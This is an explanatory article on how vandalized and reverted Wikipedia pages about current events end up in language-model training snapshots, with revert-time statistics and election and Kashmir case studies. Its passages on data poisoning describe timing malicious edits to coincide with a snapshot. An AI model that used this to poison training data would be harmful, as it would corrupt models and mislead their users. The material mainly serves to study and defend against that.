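# Training data integrity when wiki pages about current events are repeatedly vandalized and reverted

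## How does a wiki page become training text?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text that developers gather before training starts. Wikipedia is a standard part of these collections. Anyone can edit it, so a page about a political event may change many times in a day as people update it, vandalize it, and revert the vandalism. A training set usually holds one fixed copy of the page, which doesn't include later edits, so the integrity of the data depends on the state of the page when it was copied.

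In an invented example, the prime minister of a small country offers to resign, and the Wikipedia page on the crisis goes through five versions in one afternoon.

| Revision | Saved at | Content of the page |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | 13:40 | An accurate account: the prime minister has offered to resign, and parliament will vote on Thursday |
| 502 | 14:10 | Nothing, because someone has deleted all the text |
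| 503 | 14:16 | The 13:40 text again |
| 504 | 15:31 | The same account, plus a false sentence: police have arrested the prime minister |
| 505 | 15:52 | The 13:40 text again |

A program that copies the page at 14:05 gets the accurate account, and one that copies it at 14:12 gets an empty page. A copy made at 15:40 includes the false claim that police arrested the prime minister, written in the same sober prose as the sentences around it, with nothing in the text to mark it as false. The live page is accurate again by 16:00, but the 15:40 copy still contains the claim, and if a developer puts that copy into a training set, the model trains on it.

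### What editors do to a page

Each time someone saves a page, Wikipedia's software stores a revision, which includes the page's full text at that moment, its own number, the time and the author's name. Numbers rise with every edit, so a page's later revisions have higher numbers. Older revisions stay in the page's public history. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, xcollazo (2026), an engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, counted 174,012 new revisions on English Wikipedia in one day of March 2026, about two a second, on top of more than 1.3 billion earlier ones.

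A revert is an edit that undoes one or more earlier edits, usually by restoring an earlier revision. It takes a few clicks, since the old text is still in the history, and it adds a new revision without erasing the bad one. The restored text matches the older revision exactly, so software can find most reverts by comparing short fingerprints of the text, which is how xcollazo identified them. A revert can also remove good edits. If an honest editor had added the date of a party meeting to the invented page at 15:35, a hasty revert to the 13:40 text would have removed the date along with the arrest.

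Vandalism is an edit meant to damage a page. It includes nonsense, insults, deliberate falsehoods and blanking (removing all or most of the text). Bots catch much of the crude vandalism. ClueBot NG, which two Wikipedia editors built in 2010, scores new edits with machine learning and reverts those it classes as vandalism without human review. A plausible false sentence about an arrest is much harder for such a program to detect than a page full of swear words. The term "bad revision" covers vandalized pages as well as pages that someone has filled with unreliable text from a language model. Bad revisions can last anywhere from seconds to years.

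Edit wars differ from vandalism because the editors undo each other's changes over disagreements about the content, and each side may sincerely think it is repairing the page. In 2008, 20 people made 105 reverts in an edit war over the biography of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, Turkey's first president. Since 2004, Wikipedia has barred each editor from making more than three reverts on a page within a day, which slows edit wars but doesn't end them. A copy of a page taken during an edit war may be one-sided without containing any vandalism, so a vandalism filter would let it through.

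Administrators can protect a page that attracts disruptive edits. Semi-protection prevents editing by anyone whose account is less than four days old or has made fewer than ten edits. A stricter level requires an account to be at least thirty days old and have made at least 500 edits, and full protection allows only administrators to edit. Administrators usually protect a page after someone requests it, and people tend to make the request once the disruptive edits have begun.

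A more cautious system is Flagged Revisions, a software extension that hides new edits from ordinary readers until an experienced editor approves them. German Wikipedia applies it to all articles. English Wikipedia began a trial of a version called "pending changes" in 2010, dropped it in 2011, and brought it back for selected pages after a discussion in 2012. Under this system, most readers would never have seen the 15:31 falsehood, though it would have stayed in the page's history. An outside program that copies the page as an anonymous reader should get the last approved revision, but a file of latest revisions contains the newest save, approved or not.

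### Official dumps

The oldest route from wiki to training set is the dump, a copy of a whole wiki that anyone can download. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes dumps of all its public wikis. The files contain wikitext, the markup that editors type, in a structured format with metadata about each revision. The Foundation publishes new dumps monthly. Until January 2026 it also published mid-month dumps, which it ended under a decision in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026).

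A dump comes as several files, and the choice of file determines how much of a page's history is available. Wikimedia's *testwikidatawiki dump progress on 20240501* (2024), a status page for one small test wiki, lists a file with current versions only and another with the complete edit history. In the invented case, the first would hold only the revision of the crisis page that was newest when the export reached it. The second would hold all five revisions, so a reader could see that 505 had undone 504.

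Most training sets are built from the first kind. *wikimedia_filtered*, the wiki portion of the openly licensed Common Pile corpus, uses the March 2025 dumps and keeps only the most recent version of each page. It also includes talk pages, where editors argue about changes, so it may incidentally capture some of the context of a dispute. Using only the latest versions is understandable because they make a far smaller download and the latest revision of an encyclopedia article is usually the best one.

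Dumps keep the revision number and time. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, most builders convert the dump to plain text with their own scripts and in doing so discard who made the revision and when. Wikimedia Enterprise is the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm and has a rival product to promote, but the Foundation's own dataset also lacks this information. That dataset, which was built from the dumps of 1 November 2023 and has been used by many developers, has four fields per article: the page's identifier, address, title and text. To find out which revision a suspicious sentence came from, a reader would have to compare the text with the page's public history around that date, which is feasible for one page but tedious for a thousand.

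### Crawls of the rendered page

Crawlers are programs that visit web pages one after another and save what each site sends to a browser. For a wiki, this is the finished HTML page, with its menus and footers, instead of the wikitext. The most important crawls for language models come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that releases a new one roughly every month. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open Olmo 3 models, and 100% of those in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb.

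A web crawler has no special arrangement with Wikipedia and may visit a page at any time or not at all. Common Crawl's record for each page includes the address and the time of the visit, but has no field for the wiki's revision number. MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, puts that number in the page's code and the time of the last edit in the footer. The next step, text extraction, pulls the main prose out of the HTML and usually drops both. Resiliparse, the extraction tool used for Dolma 3 and DCLM, discards boilerplate and navigation, as Graf and colleagues describe.

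If a dataset builder has kept the time of the visit, the loss is partly reversible, because the page's public history shows which revision was newest at that moment. The builder would need the time to the minute for the invented crisis page because it is edited so often, though the date would be enough for an article that rarely changes, such as one about a medieval abbey.

Crawlers also collect Wikipedia articles from other websites that republish them. Those sites update their copies on their own schedules, so one crawl may contain several versions of the same article at different addresses, and the time a crawler visited a copy is weak evidence of when its text was current.

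### The Wikimedia Enterprise feeds

Wikimedia Enterprise serves companies that want wiki content in bulk, and its records include the most information about each revision. Its *Data Model and Data Dictionary* describes three services. Snapshot delivers a whole wiki as one file, On-demand returns single articles, and Realtime sends each new revision as it happens. Article records have the same layout in all three. They contain the text as HTML and wikitext, the revision's number, the time of the edit, details about the editor, and the number and length of the previous revision. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* explains that they can also include a breaking-news flag and an estimate of the chance that editors will revert the revision.

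According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Snapshot API* documentation, anyone with a free account gets new snapshots on the first day of each month, and paying customers can get them daily. The documentation's sample record, for the article on squirrels, shows a revision saved on 10 June 2026 at 08:38:57. It also shows that the page is semi-protected indefinitely and that 382 people are watching it for changes.

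Some of these fields would help with the invented page. Its 14:12 record would arrive without article text, because the feeds omit an empty body, but would still include the length of the previous revision. A drop from thousands of characters to none is easy to detect. The false claim of an arrest would cause no such drop. A customer on the Realtime feed would receive the claim soon after 15:31 and the repair soon after 15:52, and would have the right text at the end of the day only if it processed both.

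Several public datasets are now made this way. Guilherme Penedo built Hugging Face's *FineWiki* from August 2025 snapshots. It contains 61.6 million pages in 325 languages, each with its revision number and the time of its last edit. Wikimedia Enterprise has also released English and French articles on Hugging Face and, with its *Wikipedia Kaggle Dataset using Structured Contents Snapshot* (2025), on the data-science site Kaggle. The May 2026 update of the Hugging Face version has about 10.5 million articles and identifies the exact revision of each.

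FineWiki takes its text from the August snapshot, which contained the latest revision of each page at the time. The revision number doesn't show whether that revision was good, but anyone can use it to find the revision in the page's history and check whether someone later reverted it.

### How much of a training set is Wikipedia?

Wikipedia's share of training text has fallen a long way. Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google trained BERT, an influential 2018 language model, on about 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words from books, so Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the total. English Wikipedia had a weight of 1.5% in the Pile, a corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. Graf and colleagues report that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. These figures count different things (words, weighted bytes and documents), so they aren't directly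 comparable, but the decline is clear. The share fell because builders added enormous amounts of other text, not because Wikipedia shrank.

The Dolma 3 figure covers the separate Wikipedia portion. Wiki pages can also enter through a crawl, sometimes in large amounts. Jesse Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that English Wikipedia was the second-largest site in C4, a corpus Google made from a single Common Crawl release. Some builders remove wiki pages from their crawl data to avoid duplicates, and others leave them in.

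Wikipedia can also make up a larger share of the training than of the collected text, because builders often train on it several times. The clearest published example is GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020. Wikipedia made up 3 billion of their roughly 499 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.6%, but 3% of the tokens used in training. Training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times, but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text once. A false sentence in the Wikipedia portion was therefore used three or four times, while a false sentence on a given crawled page had a less than even chance of being used at all.

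Wikipedia's 1.5% weight in the Pile likewise includes three passes over the text. Builders repeat Wikipedia because they consider it cleaner than the average web page, and it is, but repetition also multiplies any bad revisions in the copy. It is hard to say how common this still is, because the companies behind the largest current models do not publish their mixtures, and document counts, like the one for Dolma 3, leave out repetition.

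### Repairs that do not reach the copy

A vandal can put false text into training data without thinking about language models. The person who added the false arrest claim at 15:31 probably wanted to fool readers that afternoon. Data poisoning means putting text into training data on purpose to change how a model behaves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier research mostly assumed an attacker could alter the training data, and studied the effects. The paper examines how an attacker could get the text in, and Wikipedia is one of the routes it describes.

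The argument by Carlini and colleagues depends on how a dataset reaches its users. Some image datasets are only lists of links, and each user downloads the pictures later. If a linked page is corrected or damaged, everyone who downloads after that gets the changed version. Wikipedia text is mostly distributed as a snapshot, which doesn't change after it is made. The researchers point out that if a moderator reverts a malicious edit after the snapshot, the edit is still in the snapshot. A prank that is reverted too late also stays in it.

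Wikipedia had a mild form of this problem long before language models. In May 2005, someone added false and defamatory claims to the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler, and they stayed there for four months. After Wikipedia removed them, they remained for another three weeks on Answers.com and Reference.com, which republished Wikipedia's articles. Those sites eventually picked up the correction because they kept taking new copies.

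Volunteers repair the live page, often within minutes, but their edits don't change copies that have already been made. Next month's snapshot will include the corrected article, so developers can use it to train new models. The older file stays in circulation unchanged, as Wikimedia's 2023 dataset has, and a model already trained on it does not change when the page does. Wikimedia Enterprise warns that its snapshots may include a few articles that editors have deleted, and tells customers who find one to download the next snapshot.

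## How long does a bad edit stay up, and how often will a copy catch it?

The chance that a copy catches a bad revision depends on how often people damage the page and how long the damage stays up. The invented crisis page was blank for 6 minutes and contained the false claim of an arrest for 21. The page was therefore bad for 27 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so a program that copied it at a random moment that day had a 1.9% chance of getting a bad revision. Estimating this for real pages requires data on revert times, meaning how long bad revisions stay up before someone undoes them.

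### How quickly editors undo bad edits

Carlini and colleagues timed reverts on English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. About half came within 5 minutes of the edit they undid. Roughly 35% took more than 30 minutes, 32% more than an hour, and 10% more than a day. Repair slows sharply after the early reverts. About nine in ten of the reverted edits that lasted half an hour also lasted an hour, and nearly a third of those that lasted an hour lasted more than a day.

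The researchers put the average at 2.5 hours, which is best read as a minimum. If a tenth of the edits lasted at least 24 hours, those edits alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average, and the edits that lasted between an hour and a day add at least 13 minutes more. The true average depends heavily on how long that tenth lasted. If those edits stayed up for a week on average, the overall average would be about 17 hours.

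Carlini and colleagues estimated revert times by searching the comments that editors attach to their changes for words such as "revert" or the abbreviation "rv". Vandalizing pages and timing the repairs would have been the most accurate method, but they considered it unethical. They assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it. On the invented page, if an honest editor had added a date at 15:35, their method would have timed the 15:52 revert from that edit and recorded 17 minutes instead of 21.

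That error is small, but the method can make much larger ones. If a false sentence stays on a page for three weeks while other people edit the text around it, the method counts only the time since the last of their edits. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) notes that reverts usually follow directly after the damaging edit, so the assumption is right most of the time. But more time gives other people more chances to edit the page, so the exceptions are probably concentrated among long-lived edits, which affect the average most.

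A search of comments also misses reverts that editors describe in other words. Comparing fingerprints of the text avoids this problem, and *Wiki-Reliability* (2021) cites research suggesting that this method finds 94% of reverts. The comparison also identifies the revision that the editor restored, and therefore every edit that the revert removed. Neither method can measure how long a bad edit stays up if nobody has reverted it yet.

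Measurements from other years also show many quick repairs and a few very slow ones. Fernanda Viégas and colleagues reported in 2004 that editors repaired half of all mass deletions within about 3 minutes, but a few lasted so long that the average repair time was about a week.

*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), which has the newest figures, identified 12,666 article edits by newcomers that were reverted within 48 hours. The newcomers themselves undid 1,375 of these, mostly to correct small mistakes or remove test edits, after a median of one minute. When another editor made the revert, the median was 105 minutes.

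The 105-minute figure covers newcomers' edits, and newcomers make many honest mistakes, which usually take a person to judge. Carlini and colleagues included edits by everyone, and bots remove much of the crude vandalism among them very quickly. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Wikipedia has become twenty times slower at reverting bad edits since 2022. The 105-minute figure may still be the better guide to how long a plausible falsehood stays up, since a bot is less likely to catch one.

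Some slow reverts have nothing to do with damage. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) found that the median time for one bot to revert another was 62 days across the language editions it covered. On English Wikipedia, the median rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. The study treats a long delay as a sign that the bots were probably not in conflict. For example, a bot that changes a link years after another bot added it may just be updating the page. Some of the slowest reverts in the 2021–2022 data may also be unrelated to damage, which would make damage seem to last longer than it did. Timing the wrong edit has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

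### Filters, bots and patrollers

Wikipedia's first layer of defence acts before an edit appears. Volunteers write rules called edit filters, which the software checks whenever someone tries to save a page. A filter can warn the person or block the edit, such as when a new account tries to delete most of an article. Page protection also acts at this stage. Both reduce the number of bad revisions but don't affect how long the remaining ones last.

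Programs can score an edit almost immediately after it goes live. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) tested ORES, a scoring service for Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, on 1,000 random edits and found a median response time of 0.53 seconds. Speed is therefore not the main obstacle to automatic repair. When a bot reverts edits without human review, each false alarm removes an honest person's work, so operators normally limit such bots to obvious cases.

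Less certain cases go to people. Volunteers called patrollers watch the feed of recent changes, often with software that puts the most suspicious edits first. The scoring can be less strict here because a person checks each edit before reverting it. *This machine kills trolls*, a history of Wikipedia's anti-vandalism tools, describes an early bot called AntiVandalBot that removed obvious vandalism by itself and sent borderline cases to a program called VandalProof for a person to judge. Other editors keep lists of pages they care about and check the changes when they next log in, which may be minutes or days later.

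The anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages as natural experiments and found that the overall time to revert almost doubled. Editors reverted a smaller share of edits while the bot was down, but they eventually reverted the bad edits they had missed.

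### Hoaxes that last for months

Defences that work within minutes are weakest against text that looks normal. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 hoax articles on English Wikipedia, each about something that didn't exist. Editors had found and deleted all of them. Trusted volunteers checked 80% of all new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day.

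Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of this check, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. One in a hundred lasted more than a year. The longer a hoax had survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving. A hoax that survived the first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

Part of the reason is that hoaxes are hard to recognize by reading them. The researchers showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. The participants chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to trust well-formatted articles. Wikipedia's editors gave "good article" status to a hoax about a "Bicholim conflict" that never took place, and it kept that status for about five years until someone exposed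 it in 2012.

These figures cover whole hoax articles, not false sentences in genuine ones. Such sentences don't go through the check for new articles, though they do appear in the feed of recent changes. Kumar and colleagues left them out because Wikipedia has no way to label a single fact as false, which makes them hard to collect. They can persist too, as the false claims about John Seigenthaler did for four months. The study couldn't count hoaxes that nobody had found, so the slowest cases are probably more common than its figures suggest.

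### The chance of catching a bad revision

The calculation for the invented page works for any page. If bad edits don't overlap, the share of time a page spends in a bad state over a long period is the number of bad edits per day multiplied by their average duration in days. That share is also the chance that a copy made at a random moment is bad. For example, ten bad edits a day that last 6 minutes each add up to one hour, or 4.2% of the day.

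| Bad edits to the page | Average duration | Chance that a randomly timed copy is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Ten a day | 6 minutes | 4.2% |
| One a month | 5 minutes | 0.01% |
| One a month | 2.5 hours | 0.35% |
| One a year | 2.5 hours | 0.03% |
| One a year | 4 months | 33% |

The chance that a copy catches a bad edit depends on the average time such edits stay up, not the median. For a page with one bad edit a month, the average of 2.5 hours gives a risk of 0.35%, thirty times the 0.01% given by the median of 5 minutes. Wikipedia usually repairs vandalism within minutes, but the edits that stay up longer account for most of the risk.

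A page that people rarely damage can also be riskier than one they damage constantly. A single falsehood that stays up for four months, as the one about Seigenthaler did, would appear in a third of the possible copies from that year, compared with 4.2% for the page with ten bad edits a day.

When bad edits overlap, the formula counts the shared minutes twice and overstates the risk. The error is small when the risk is low. If the ten daily edits came at independent random times, the risk would be 4.1% rather than the formula's 4.2%.

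Bad edits tend to cluster, so a yearly average can greatly understate the risk during a bad week. In *VEWS* (2015), a study of Wikipedia vandals, 34% of vandals' returns to a page came after someone had reverted their previous edit there, compared with 5% for other users. *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014) reports that the chance that the next edit is a revert falls as time passes since the last revert. Pages in its sample usually went no more than a day without one. Those reverts include ordinary disagreements, so they don't measure the rate of vandalism. The risk for a page about a political crisis therefore depends on when in the crisis someone copies it.

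The same formula gives a rough count of bad pages across a whole wiki. English Wikipedia gets about 174,000 new revisions a day. If 5% of them were bad, a share chosen only for illustration, and these stayed up for 2.5 hours on average, about 900 pages would contain a bad edit at any moment. Even if all 900 were articles, they would be only about one in 8,000 of English Wikipedia's more than 7 million articles. If the average were a full day, the count would be about 8,700.

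Estimates of how often readers see vandalism don't measure how often a copy will catch it, because they give far more weight to articles with more visitors. *This machine kills trolls* cites a study of the years 2003 to 2006 that put the chance of a visitor seeing a damaged article in the thousandths, though that chance was rising exponentially. (The description matches work that Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues published in 2007.) A copy of the whole wiki includes each article once, so an obscure page that few people check counts as much as a famous one.

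### Copies over-sample long-lived damage

Suppose that 90% of bad edits last 5 minutes and 10% last a day, for an average of about 2.5 hours. Out of every 100 bad edits, the 90 short ones stay up for a total of 7.5 hours and the 10 long ones for 240 hours. About 97% of the bad revisions in a copy made at a random moment will therefore be the day-long kind, although they make up only a tenth of bad edits.

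Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. It also affects people who arrive at a bus stop at a random time, because they are more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one.

Real data on hoaxes show a similar imbalance. Only 4% of the hoaxes went unflagged for more than a month after the check for new articles. Even on the most cautious reading of the published percentages, that 4% accounts for at least 85% of the total time hoaxes spent unflagged after the check. A randomly timed copy would therefore catch mostly these long-lasting hoaxes.

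Much of the vandalism in a page's history is crude and is removed quickly. Evidence on hoaxes suggests that plausible falsehoods take longer to notice. If so, they should make up a larger share of the bad revisions in a copy than of those in the page's history. The bad revisions in a copy should also come more often from pages that few people watch. A filter that looks for swear words and empty pages would miss most of these revisions.

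The median overstates the benefit of faster bots. In the example with 5-minute and day-long edits, reverting the 5-minute edits after 1 minute would reduce the number of bad revisions in copies by about 2%, while reverting the day-long edits in half the time would reduce it by about 48%.

### Thousands of pages in 23 minutes

The formula gives an average over time, which can hide events that damage many pages at once. On 5 March 2026, Wikimedia Foundation staff accidentally ran a malicious script while checking the security of user scripts, small programs that editors write to customize the site. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, reports that the script spread between accounts by copying itself into their script pages. Accounts with advanced permissions then posted a Russian message meaning "closing the project" across Meta-Wiki, where volunteers coordinate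 Wikimedia's work.

*Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages* (2026) quotes a Wikimedia Foundation statement that the code was active for 23 minutes. The technology news site BleepingComputer put the number of altered pages at about 3,996, and The Signpost and SC Media, a cybersecurity outlet, repeat that figure. If all the changes happened while the code was active, the worm altered about 170 pages a minute. English Wikipedia normally gets about 120 revisions a minute from all its editors and bots.

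The Foundation stopped the spread by making its wikis read-only for about two hours by its own account, or about one hour according to The Signpost. This also kept ordinary volunteers from repairing pages, so staff restored them. They did not roll back the database, which would have erased good edits too.

SC Media's summary describes damage on several wikis, including Wikipedia, but the Foundation's statement places the deleted pages on Meta-Wiki. The incident probably put little false text into copies of the encyclopedia, and a repeated message about closing the project would be easy to filter out anyway. But the same method could have altered articles.

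If a script damaged 4,000 articles during the same hour, the effect on a dataset would depend on how its builder copied them. A crawler that visited each article once in that 30-day month, at unrelated times, would catch five or six bad revisions on average, because an hour is 1/720 of the month. A program that copied all 4,000 articles at the same moment would have the same average, but would almost always catch none and very occasionally catch them all. Someone who knew when that program would run could time the damage so that it copied every bad revision.

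## What is different about pages on current events?

The formula for the chance of catching a bad revision treats a page as settled except for bad edits. A page about an ongoing political event may not settle for weeks. The facts change, many people edit at once, and those who disagree about the event often disagree about what the page should say. A copy can therefore be out of date as well as vandalized or one-sided, and the edit history is harder to interpret.

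### The first days of a news page

Breaking news dominates both editing and reading on Wikipedia in any given month, according to *Hot Off the Wiki* (2013). Much of the editing happens in a short time. *Staying in the Loop* (Keegan, Gergle and Contractor, 2012) compared 76 pages about airliner accidents started within 96 hours of the crash with 153 started later. On average, pages in the first group received 56% of their revisions in the first week, 17% over the next six months and 26% after that.

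The researchers drew each page's history as a network, linking each editor to the person whose revision they replaced. On the pages started later, the links tended to form long chains of people who made one change and never returned. On the breaking-news pages, the same people kept returning and editing after one another. This pattern faded after the first week, and the breaking-news pages gradually came to look like the others. A page that changes every minute during the event may get few edits several months later.

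After the Newtown school shooting in December 2012, Keegan wrote an article, republished by Nieman Lab, that compared the first 48 hours of seven pages about mass shootings. The first edits came within two to three hours of each attack, and a day later people were still saving changes every few minutes, even at 3 a.m. The Virginia Tech page had 5,025 revisions in its first 48 hours, or one every 34 seconds on average, so two crawlers that visited a minute apart would probably have saved different text.

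Most of these editors were new to such pages. Of the 3,262 people who edited at least one of the seven pages, 3,040 edited only one. A few experienced editors arrived within hours, but they mostly made minor corrections and fixed references.

Editors remove much of the early text for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. When little is known, they fill the page with lists of condolences and reactions from politicians, which they remove as better information arrives. The Newtown and Virginia Tech pages both shrank suddenly after about 36 hours. A program that treated every large deletion as blanking would wrongly flag both.

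### Edits and reverts during the 2024 US election

The most direct evidence on political pages comes from Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026), who studied US politicians' pages during the 2024 presidential election cycle in *Editorial governance under pressure*. They used a machine-learning model to give edits a revert-risk score, the estimated probability that an edit will be reverted. They also used change-point detection, a statistical method that finds the dates when the usual level of a series shifts, for example from five edits a day to forty, and labelled more than 1,700 edits by hand.

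The number of edits and their revert risk rose significantly around major political events. Republicans' pages, and Donald Trump's in particular, received substantially more edits than Democrats' pages and had a higher revert risk. Editors quickly reverted edits with high risk scores, but problematic edits with lower scores could stay up for a long time.

A revert-risk model learns from past reverts, so it predicts which edits editors will undo for any reason, and a higher risk doesn't necessarily mean more falsehood. Only about 1% of the hand-labelled edits, or roughly 17, contained overt misinformation, and the problem in those was more often biased language than factual error. Seventeen cases are too few to establish the exact mix, but the low total suggests that outright lies were a small part of the activity.

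The Wikimedia Foundation did its own analysis of the same election. Its project log, *Essential work* (XiaoXiao-WMF, 2024), describes a list of about 1,100 articles on candidates, members of Congress, state races and ballot measures. The analysts counted 142,538 revisions from January to October 2024 and defined a high-risk edit as one with a score of at least 0.95.

| | All edits | High-risk edits |
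|---|---|---|
| Number | 142,538 | 753 |
| Share reverted | 9.5% | 77% |
| A quarter of reverts came within | 7 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Half came within | 92 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Three quarters came within | 19.6 hours | 17 minutes |

The two-minute repairs were to high-risk edits, which made up only 578 of the 13,523 edits that editors reverted. The other 96% had scores below 0.95 and account for nearly all the slow reverts. *HelloFresh* (2024) reports that editors reverted 300,000 of about 7 million edits across Wikipedia in January 2024, or 4.3%. The share on election pages was more than twice as high, though the two sources may have counted reverts differently.

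These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many reverted edits a copy would contain. Since a quarter of the reverted edits lasted at least 19.6 hours, the average must be at least 5.3 hours. With about 44 such edits a day, at least ten would have been live at any moment, or nearly one for every hundred articles on the list. Not all of them were bad edits, but the rate is still much higher than the rough estimate of one article in 8,000 for English Wikipedia as a whole, which assumed that 5% of edits were bad.

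News doesn't explain every quarrel between editors, and some pages are contested all the time. *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015) examined shifts in the level of conflict on some of the site's most-edited pages. Of 1,367 shifts that news might have caused, it could reliably link fewer than 2% to unusual spikes in news coverage. George W. Bush's election win in 2004 coincided with a shift, but Michael Jackson's death in 2009 did not. A news event can bring a burst of edits to a page without changing how its regular editors treat one another.

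### One event in three languages

On 5 August 2019 the Indian government revoked the partial autonomy that Article 370 of India's constitution had given Jammu and Kashmir, a region that both India and Pakistan claim. *Understanding Wikipedia Practices Through Hindi, Urdu, and English Takes* (Hickman, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) compared how three editions of Wikipedia covered the region, using edit histories, translated articles and interviews with six editors.

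On the day of the revocation, the English page on Article 370 had 2.53 million views, the Hindi page 380,000 and the Urdu page 382. Within days, English editors expanded their page from about 37 to more than 60 kilobytes, and Hindi editors expanded theirs from just under 18 to almost 26. The Urdu page stayed at about 5 kilobytes.

The speed of reverts varied even more. The table gives the number of reverts on each page and the median time they took.

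| Page | English | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 370 | 163; 37 minutes | 21; 9.5 hours | None |
| 2019 Pulwama attack | 42; 27 minutes | 13; 77 days | 2; time unknown |
| Insurgency in Jammu and Kashmir | 43; 3.1 hours | 24; 72 days | No page |
| Kashmir conflict | 152; 3.6 hours | 27; 1.6 hours | 1; 3 hours |
| Jammu and Kashmir Reorganisation Act | 81; 34 minutes | 4; 1.4 hours | 1; under a minute |

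The counts understate the difference, because the researchers used only the latest 500 edits for most English pages, while the Hindi and Urdu data went back to each page's creation. The 77-day figure is less reliable than it looks. It is both the median and the upper quartile for the Hindi Pulwama page, which suggests that one late revert undid several edits at once.

Fast reverts didn't guarantee neutral text. Hindi editors reverted edits faster than English editors on the page about the Kashmir conflict, yet the Hindi page contained some of the most openly partisan passages in the study, including a claim that 98% of Kashmiris "love India". Such passages were still there when the researchers submitted their paper.

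Pages with few reverts could still have problems. Urdu editors reverted only 4 of 255 edits to their four pages. The researchers attribute this partly to the community's small size, which one Urdu administrator estimated at about 100 editors from Pakistan. Some South Asian editors also settle disagreements on WhatsApp or Facebook, so a page's history may not show that there was a dispute.

Bots may explain part of the gap between editions. In a comparison by the Wikimedia Foundation, Italian Wikipedia had no bots reverting low-quality edits, and its editors reverted a smaller share of them and took longer. A dataset builder who copies many language editions on the same day should therefore expect some to have more bad edits still in place than others.

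### Four states that a copy may catch

A copy of a news page can go wrong in several ways, and each leaves a different trace in the page's history. The invented crisis page shows the differences.

| State of the copy | Text on the invented page | What the later history shows |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | Police have arrested the prime minister, which is false | Someone reverts it, and it stays out |
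| One side of an edit war | The prime minister is leaving "in disgrace" | Editors remove and restore the phrase several times |
| A true report removed for lack of a source | No mention that the finance minister has also resigned | The report returns once a newspaper confirms it |
| A correct statement that events have overtaken | Parliament will vote on Thursday, in a copy used on Friday | An ordinary edit updates it, with no revert |

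Some edits are plain vandalism, which nobody defends as a reasonable account of the subject. The worm that posted the same Russian message across Meta-Wiki in March 2026 is one example. An English Wikipedia administrator told Hickman and colleagues about another, in which a vandal went from one language edition to the next posting a picture of a chimpanzee captioned as Omar al-Bashir, the former president of Sudan.

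A copy of a page made during an edit war can contain text that is mostly true but slanted. In September 2026, an account called 4hgoat rewrote part of the page on Amish Shah, a Democratic candidate for the US House of Representatives in Arizona. *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the account replaced a description of Shah as a "moderate Democrat" with mentions of his appearance at a 2019 panel organized by the Democratic Socialists of America and his past support for Medicare for All, a plan for government health insurance. The new selection of facts matched the Republican campaign against Shah.

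The rewrite stayed up in some form from 21 September until an administrator restored the earlier wording on 8 October. The page received about 10,800 views in that period. Wikimedia Enterprise's free monthly snapshot was dated 1 October, and a copy made that day would have contained the slanted text. Administrators later blocked 4hgoat and 12 other accounts as sockpuppets, which are accounts that pose as unrelated people. Some had tried to restore text minutes or hours after administrators blocked earlier accounts for doing the same.

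Slanted editing can also favour a candidate. IBTimes UK's *Abdul El-Sayed's Wikipedia Page Lost References to Controversies Before Senate Win* (2026) describes an account that removed or softened unflattering material before El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan. The two researchers who identified the edits found no proof that the campaign was involved. A reader of the copied page would have no reason to suspect an omission.

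Editors may delete true reports because Wikipedia asks for published, reliable sources, and early news often has none. The Urdu administrator whom Hickman and colleagues interviewed said that editors delete any controversial addition without a reference. *A History of Newswork on Wikipedia* (Keegan, 2013) traces some of the site's limits on news coverage to the September 11 attacks. Editors added so much material about them that the community wrote policies to distinguish an encyclopedia from a news source or a memorial.

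An extreme case began in November 2008, when the Taliban kidnapped the New York Times reporter David Rohde in Afghanistan. The newspaper kept the news quiet for fear of endangering him, and Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales helped keep it off the site. When someone repeatedly added the kidnapping to Rohde's page, administrators removed it and locked the page. They could justify this under the ordinary rules because no source that Wikipedia considered reliable had reported it. Nearly any copy of the page saved after the kidnapping and before Rohde escaped in June 2009 would have left it out. Most removals for lack of a source involve no secret, and the information should be missing for much less time because editors can restore it as soon as a reliable outlet confirms it.

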